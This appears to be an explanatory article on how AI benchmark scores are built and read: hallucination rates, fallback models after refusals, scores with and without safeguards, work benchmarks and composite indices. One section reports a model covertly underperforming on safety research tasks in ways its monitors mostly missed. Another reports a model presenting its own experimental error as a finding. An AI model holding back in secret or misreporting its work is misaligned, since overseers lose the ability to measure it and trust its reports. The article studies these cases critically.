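$$A = 80 - 8\lambda, \qquad B = 84 - 16\lambda$$

They are equal when $\lambda = 0.5$, so A is the better choice whenever an error does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. An error does almost no harm to someone brainstorming product names. A false citation in a court filing could do far more harm than a correct one does good. Artificial Analysis uses an even stricter rule in its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, where one material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

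None of these rules shows how A would score if it answered every question. Its score would be between 80 and 92, and it would need to get only 5 of the 12 refused questions right to beat B. If it did as well on those 12 as on the questions it answered, it would get about 11 right. The refused questions may be harder than the rest, but A would have to do much worse on them to finish behind B.

If A had abstained on those 12 questions because it didn't know the answers, all three scores would be the same. But A would probably get few of the 12 right if forced to answer, so there would be much less reason to think it is the more capable model.

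### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that separates wrong answers from abstentions. It tests whether models know facts and whether they recognize what they don't know. The Artificial Analysis team wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones and corrected others.

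A grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If $c$, $w$, $p$ and $n$ are the shares of questions with each mark, the net score is

$$\text{net score} = 100(c - w)$$

This is the third rule from the example above. A model that never answers scores zero, and one with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

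$$H = \frac{w}{w+p+n} = \frac{w}{1-c}$$

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's answers are wrong.

The net score can hide opposite changes in accuracy and guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the older question set:

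| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly but guessed more often on the rest, and the two effects canceled out.

Leading models had very different hallucination rates in October and November 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. It had earlier reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, so the rate can depend heavily on the effort setting.

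A model that knows little can still get a low rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure. Small models tend to know fewer facts, yet LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. On the older board, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an accuracy of 0%.

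Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those figures means that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. It didn't answer 21% of questions correctly, and 12 out of 21 gives a hallucination rate of about 57%.

Compare a model like that with a cautious one that knows much less:

| Out of 100 questions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
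| Correct | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Abstained | 8 | 72 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 13% | 29% |

D has a far lower hallucination rate, but the answers it gives are more than twice as likely to be wrong.

The hallucination rate is still useful because it shows what may happen when people ask about things the model doesn't know. If C and D each knew only 20% of the answers in some obscure field and kept guessing at their current rates, C would give 48 wrong answers per 100 questions and D would give 8.

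Models can guess less without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in accuracy with a rate of 88% (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and Google's latest models have much lower rates. The older figures come from the original question set, though, so the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more.

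"Hallucination" means something else in other tests. OpenAI reports a 4.2% rate for GPT-6 Astra on its internal hallucination benchmark, which seems to count misleading claims about the model's own capabilities.

AA-Omniscience also doesn't separate refusals from abstentions. If a safety filter blocks a biology question and no other model answers it, the block counts the same as an "I don't know" in the hallucination rate. A stricter filter could therefore make a model look better at recognizing its limits.

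These rates can affect the overall ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. The 39-point difference in hallucination rate between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 accounts for about 2 index points. In November, Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59. If both had guessed equally often and nothing else had changed, Opus 5.5 would probably have been ahead.

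### When a second model answers

Some services pass a refused question to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Filters check each request for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A flagged request can go to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

If model A from the earlier example had a fallback that correctly answered 9 of the 12 questions A refused, A's entry would score 89 and beat B. But A itself would still have answered only 80 questions correctly.

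Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on and ranked it first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9 points, nearly 5 points ahead of the best model from any other lab. The fallback was used on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. The share was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and AA-Omniscience, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work. Anthropic reported that the fallback was used in under 5% of user sessions on average.

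Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, objected to index entries in which a second model answers questions the first declines. The reply was that the index ranks services. Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 declines, so the combined score is a fair estimate of what their users get. But it is a poor basis for claiming that Fable 5 itself is more capable than a rival, because some of the points come from Opus 4.8's answers.

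On HLE, Fable 5 scored 53%, and Opus 4.8 scored more than 7 points lower, or about 46%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, its answers contributed roughly 4 points to Fable 5's score. With refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 would then have scored about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8. In the extreme case where Opus 4.8 got every flagged question right, Fable 5 would have scored 44% and fallen behind.

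*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that requests through the API got a plain refusal unless the customer turned the fallback on. A company that left it off would get less than the index suggested. The fallback also makes costs harder to interpret because rerouted requests still count toward the bill, as The Decoder notes.

The Batch also reports that Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores with the fallback and another that counted refusals as failures. The second method barely changed Fable 5's score on the company's overall index, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on the science test GPQA Diamond, the model's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

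The GPQA scores also put a limit on how well Fable 5 did on the questions it answered itself. The fallback supplied 37.62 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62% of the questions and answered at most 62.38%. Its accuracy on the ones it answered was therefore at least

$$\frac{55.56}{62.38} = 89\%$$

So 94th place reflects Anthropic's filters far more than the model's knowledge of science. The ranking still matters to a chemist who wants to use the model without a fallback.

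Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without Opus 4.8's help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On all the tasks, counting those where Opus 4.8 helped, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so GPT-5.5 ranked above Fable 5 either way. Using the same tasks for every model avoids the main problem with excluding refusals, although those tasks may not be typical of the full test.

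This kind of comparison requires a record of which model produced each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, recorded each switch between models in a separate log but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want to expose its private games. A model can therefore be missing from a leaderboard for reasons unrelated to its performance.

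Artificial Analysis now includes the fallback in the model's label, as in "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". That resolves much of the dispute for readers who notice the label and know what it means. A second score that counts refusals as failures would help more. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5 because that figure was a share of tasks, not tokens.

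### Scores with and without safeguards

Safeguards lower scores on cybersecurity and biology tests because these tests require the kind of help that the safeguards are designed to block. A request to exploit a software flaw can come from a benchmark, a company checking its own systems or a criminal, and a filter usually can't distinguish between them. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a score near zero on such a test would be almost useless as a measure of the model's knowledge.

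Developers therefore also test versions without some or all of the safeguards. An evaluator who tested only the protected version could mistake the effect of the safeguards for a lack of harmful capability. Testing without them helps developers estimate what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, and so how strong the safeguards need to be. Developers report these results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks.

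OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Without production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The public version can review and patch code but refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. The scores describe a risk that OpenAI has to manage, and most customers can't get that performance.

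Recent published scores describe several different versions, sometimes in the same announcement:

| Published result | What produced it |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis: Fable 5, 64.9 on the Intelligence Index | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests |
| Vals AI: Fable 5, 55.56% on GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 alone, with refusals counted as failures |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% on ExploitGym | Astra without production safeguards |
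| OpenAI: Fable 5.1, 30.4% on ExploitGym | Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable |
| OpenAI: Fable 5.1, 58.1% on HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 answering refused requests |
| OpenAI: no Fable score on GeneBench Pro | OpenAI left Fable out because it refused most of the questions |

The last four rows come from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI states in the main text that it tested Astra without production safeguards, but it explains how it treated the Fable models only in footnotes. Astra's 12-point lead over "Fable 5.1" on ExploitGym is actually a lead over Mythos, and the general public couldn't use either version tested. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable but may still have some, so refusals could account for part of the gap. OpenAI also lists 22.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the same test without mentioning that model's safeguards, so readers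 can't tell how much refusals lowered its score.

Leaving a model out, as OpenAI did on GeneBench Pro, is better than publishing a score that mostly reflects refusals. But the omission left only OpenAI's own models in that row of the table, so Astra's top score of 37.1% doesn't show that it is the best model at the task.

A score measured with safeguards on can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The Batch notes that Anthropic can adjust its filters at any time, and OpenAI planned to give some users less restrictive access to Astra within weeks of the launch. Buyers in medicine or security should therefore test the version they will use, with the kinds of requests they expect to make.

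### When a model does worse without refusing

All of these methods assume that the evaluator can see when a model has declined. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports a case where that assumption failed. GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when the framing was capabilities research (work to make AI more capable).

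The tasks were matched, so a lack of coding skill doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have been easier to count, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior and a grader would see only unfinished or failed work.

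If the model's skill was the same in both conditions, it completed only about five-eighths of what it could have done under the safety framing. No scoring rule can correct for this, because there are no refusals to exclude or pass to a fallback. The 16% may not be the model's limit either.

Holding back is most worrying in tests of dangerous capabilities, where it could make a model appear safer than it is. The result gives weaker grounds for doubting that failures on ordinary benchmarks are genuine, since a model has little obvious reason to hold back on a geometry problem. It also concerns only one model and one kind of work, and OpenAI found essentially no gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

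Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by giving it the same task with a different stated purpose, as OpenAI did. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, some of the original failures weren't due to inability. If the score stays the same, inability becomes more likely, but the model may be holding back in both cases.

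## Work that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can only include tasks that somebody can grade. Most jobs include a lot of work that is hard to grade, so the top model on even a sound and fairly scored leaderboard may not be the most useful to work with.

### What makes a task gradable

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks that imitate professional work. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a possible client. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces an Excel file.

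The task is self-contained and specified in advance. A real account manager might first have to find out that the client has asked for the wrong equipment. The current prices might be in one of several similar files, and a discount that wins this client might break company policy or annoy a larger client. GDPval's tasks come with only the files the model needs. Another of the three benchmarks, APEX-Agents, adds duplicate files and unrelated projects, but its tasks also leave out a company's wider policies and strategy.

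Automatic grading also misses a lot. A script can check the total on a price quote, but not whether the client will find the quote persuasive. GDPval avoids this problem by paying experts to compare the model's work with a professional's, which is slow and expensive.

These conditions leave some important abilities almost untested. All three benchmarks give the model one fixed prompt and grade one set of outputs. If the request is ambiguous, the model does better to guess than to ask a question, because nobody will answer. The score doesn't depend on how well the model would revise its work after a complaint. The prompt also states the goal, so the model rarely has to decide which of several problems is worth solving.

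### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the standard that real projects use. In those projects, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, decides whether to merge a patch into the main version.

METR paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes on GitHub, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They could not run the tests, and METR asked them not to reject a patch for failing to include new tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

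Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier or more recently. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{merge rate}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

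Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after the adjustment.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't account for that uncertainty. But even with a baseline of 55%, the average adjusted merge rate would be 41%, still far below 58%.

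Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue properly or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, which matters for a ranking. METR also converted the results into each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

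| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and each model had at most 63 passing patches. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the time horizons. GPT-5's fall fits its poor results on code quality, but the exact order of the models could easily change in a larger study.

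METR warns that the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. Better prompting, such as instructions about a project's conventions, might fix many of the rejected patches.

The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a check of 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than that, so the true merge rates may be somewhat higher, but the models may have benefited from the leniency about missing tests.

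### Tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Fixing a reported bug is still a narrow kind of work, even when a maintainer judges the result. Epoch AI has argued for a broader approach, which is to test AI on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and repeat the test as models improve. When Anson Ho, one of its researchers, first tried this in February 2026, the AI failed every task.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version from October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. The models each got their own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

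Epoch graded the models' work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee on the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

A model that scores 65% may be able to do less than 65% of the job, because the items it meets may be the easy ones and a single failure can ruin the rest of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. That finding would have misled anyone who relied on it, even if Astra had written the code well.

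Other failures were matters of judgment. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The leading models did better on coding and data analysis than on designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

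In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports average scores on Epoch's own work of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A buyer who looked only at the index would have missed the 17-point difference.

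None of the six models in the November report met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. When doing research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work won't catch many of these problems.

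The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one small employer with its own tastes and standards. If the 11 tasks count equally, each accounts for about 9 points of the average, so a few unusual tasks could produce much of a 17-point gap. GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the models in the opposite order. Its tasks cover 11 fields, including law, chip design and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they consider it bad at software engineering.

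SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects frontier AI to be most valuable, so GDPx isn't a neutral sample of work either. Epoch's result is a good reason for a similar research group to try Fable 5.2 first, but a law firm would learn more from a test on its own cases.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost about $600 each. Most involve images, video, sound or 3D models. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another needed an animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

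Human evaluators judge whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects where it is. Unlike Epoch's rubric, this scoring gives no partial credit, so a model that met 65% of the client's requirements on every project could score zero.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Score | Projects, out of 240 |
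|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

Fable 5's lead is probably real, but the five-project gap between the other two could be due to chance. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2, may do much better. The best score was 2.5% when the benchmark came out, less than a year before these results.

Part of that rise may come from better testing. Brand and Burnham point out that the first models had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a higher spending limit, $150 per project compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

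The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on earlier models. It accepted far too many of the newer models' projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI agents are weak at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It may be good enough for ranking models, but not for estimating how much paid work they can do.

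Even with human judges, how often AI matches a professional depends heavily on the choice of projects. In both GDPval and RLI, experts compare AI output with a professional's. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of RLI projects. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing and take people about seven hours. RLI's projects take longer, but their length doesn't seem to make them hard, because models did no worse on the projects that had taken freelancers the most time. Neither figure estimates the share of all paid work that AI can do.

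### When a failed task is still useful

These tests can also understate how useful a model is, because people usually guide it and correct its mistakes. Suppose it takes a person $r$ minutes to check the model's work, the work is acceptable with probability $q$, and fixing unacceptable work takes $F$ minutes. The person then spends an average of

$$r + (1-q)F$$

minutes on the task. If checking takes 10 minutes, fixing takes 30 and 40% of the work is acceptable, the average is 28 minutes. That saves more than half the time on a task that would take the person an hour alone, even though the model fails most of the time. But if checking takes 25 minutes and fixing takes 60, the average is 61 minutes and the model saves nothing.

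Some of the patches in METR's study seem to be of the first kind. METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. Counting every passing patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a success would close about a third of the unadjusted gap. But a person's help doesn't guarantee a benefit. METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about current tools.

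Whether a model is useful also depends on how good the work has to be. In an MIT study of workplace tasks reported by Fortune (2026), AI as of late 2025 produced work that was just good enough to use without edits about 65% of the time. Its chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50%, however long it had for the task. The same model could therefore be useful for routine internal notes but a poor choice for a presentation to an important client.

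Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on work benchmarks to be more useful, but mainly by changing how people work. People would do less by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as has already happened in programming. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to human experts on most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

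Sometimes a model does become good enough to take over a task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, no model may ever meet the employee standard on the tasks that remain, even as AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

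## Whether one index can stand for many tests

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own tasks, but Astra ranked first on GDPx. A composite index combines many tests into one number, so it produces a ranking even when the tests rank the models differently. Of the two best-known indices, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the single ability that would best explain all the scores.

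### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each test score $s_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1:

$$I = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and model B scores 80 and 72. At equal weights, A gets 75 and B gets 76. If mathematics has weight $w$ and coding has the rest,

$$I_A = 60 + 30w, \qquad I_B = 72 + 8w$$

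The two models tie when $w = 12/22$, or about 55%, with B ahead at lower values and A ahead at higher ones. It would be hard to argue that mathematics deserves 50% of the weight but not 56%, so this index gives little reason to prefer either model. If A had won both tests, it would have ranked first under any choice of weights.

The spread of scores on a test matters as much as its official weight. If a harder coding test halves both models' scores, to 30 for A and 36 for B, B's lead in coding shrinks from 12 points to 6, and A now leads the index 60 to 58, although the weights are still equal. For the same reason, a saturated test has little effect on the order of the top models, however much weight it has.

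Some results aren't percentages, and the index's designers have to choose how to convert them. AA-Briefcase, the test built on simulated business projects, produces a chess-style rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a 15% weight in the index, so a 100-point lead in the rating is worth 0.75 index points. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 index points.

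### One ability behind all the scores

A weighted average works best when every model has taken every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method, which became the ECI, assumes that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ follows the same S-shaped curve that educational testing uses for single items:

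$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's steepness. As with single items, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts these numbers to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

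Overlapping results put all the models on one scale. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and both scored 50%. Their average scores are equal. A third model took both tests and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a steepness of 1, the third model's capability is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and 1 unit below the hard test's. A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so the new model is 2 units more capable than the old one, although they never took the same test. In practice the steepness is also unknown, so the fit requires many such overlaps.

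Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the estimated capability. A collection with ten coding tests and two mathematics tests would skew the estimate toward coding. One Epoch AI page gives the current number of benchmarks as 41, while its methodology page lists 59 by name and gives index scores for 264 models.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index rescales these scores to 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

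The uncertainty in a model's score can be large compared with the gaps between models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4o came out 14 months later and scores 128.8, with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval, because the scale fixes its score at 130.

Before fitting the curves, Epoch rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and it raises scores on benchmarks with known errors. It estimates that 43% of the problems in the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 were flawed, so a score of 40% there becomes 40/57, or about 70%. Epoch also takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and hosting companies. One index score can therefore combine results from different settings, and a model with more runs has more chances to get a lucky high score.

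Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. Epoch AI adds that a specialized model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. The index can also overestimate the capabilities of models whose developers optimized for the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the index would understate the gap between open and proprietary models.

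### The evidence for a general factor

The best argument for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Tests of different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as tests of the same subject, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79, though Epoch's page is inconsistent about which median belongs to which group.

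Principal component analysis measures how much of this agreement one number can capture. It first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, called the first component. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it looks like general capability.

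The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as using a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch filled in many missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. But Ho and colleagues didn't fill gaps, and their single capability number still predicted scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions fit the second component. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses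 images.

Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which are not part of its formula. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

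Epoch calls the two explanations for the general factor "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. But for someone whose work is unlike anything in the training data, a high index score would be a good sign in the deep case and a much weaker one in the contingent case.

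Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. A better test would be an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily tell which skills are unusual.

### Why the leaders are harder to order

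A strong correlation across all models may reveal little about the best few. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, with standard deviation $\sigma_g$ across models, and a part specific to the test, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The correlation between two such tests is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_g = 10$ and $\sigma_e = 5$, the correlation between the two tests is 0.8. If the values follow normal distributions, the tests put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time. General ability may vary much less among the leading models. With $\sigma_g = 2$ and the same $\sigma_e$, the correlation drops to 0.14 and the tests put only 54% of pairs in the same order.

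Epoch warns about this effect in its own correlations. Its results for METR's time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

In Ho and colleagues' data, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or 5 points on the public scale. The interval for GPT-4o is 6.5 points wide. An index like this is good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but it can't reliably rank ten models whose scores are this close.

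### How a new basket changed the leader

In September and October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index several times, and the order of two leading models reversed. These are their scores at maximum effort:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (until September 4) | 66 | 61 | Fable 5.1, by 5 |
| 4.3 (September 9) | 53 | 53 | Tie |
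| 5.0 (October 27) | 49 | 57 | Astra, by 8 |

The 66 comes from Artificial Analysis's launch report on Fable 5.1, and the 61 from a note on Astra that Willison (2026) quotes. Artificial Analysis reported the tie in its announcement of version 4.3. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scores 50 on version 5.0 at its second-highest effort setting, one point more than at maximum effort but 7 points behind Astra.

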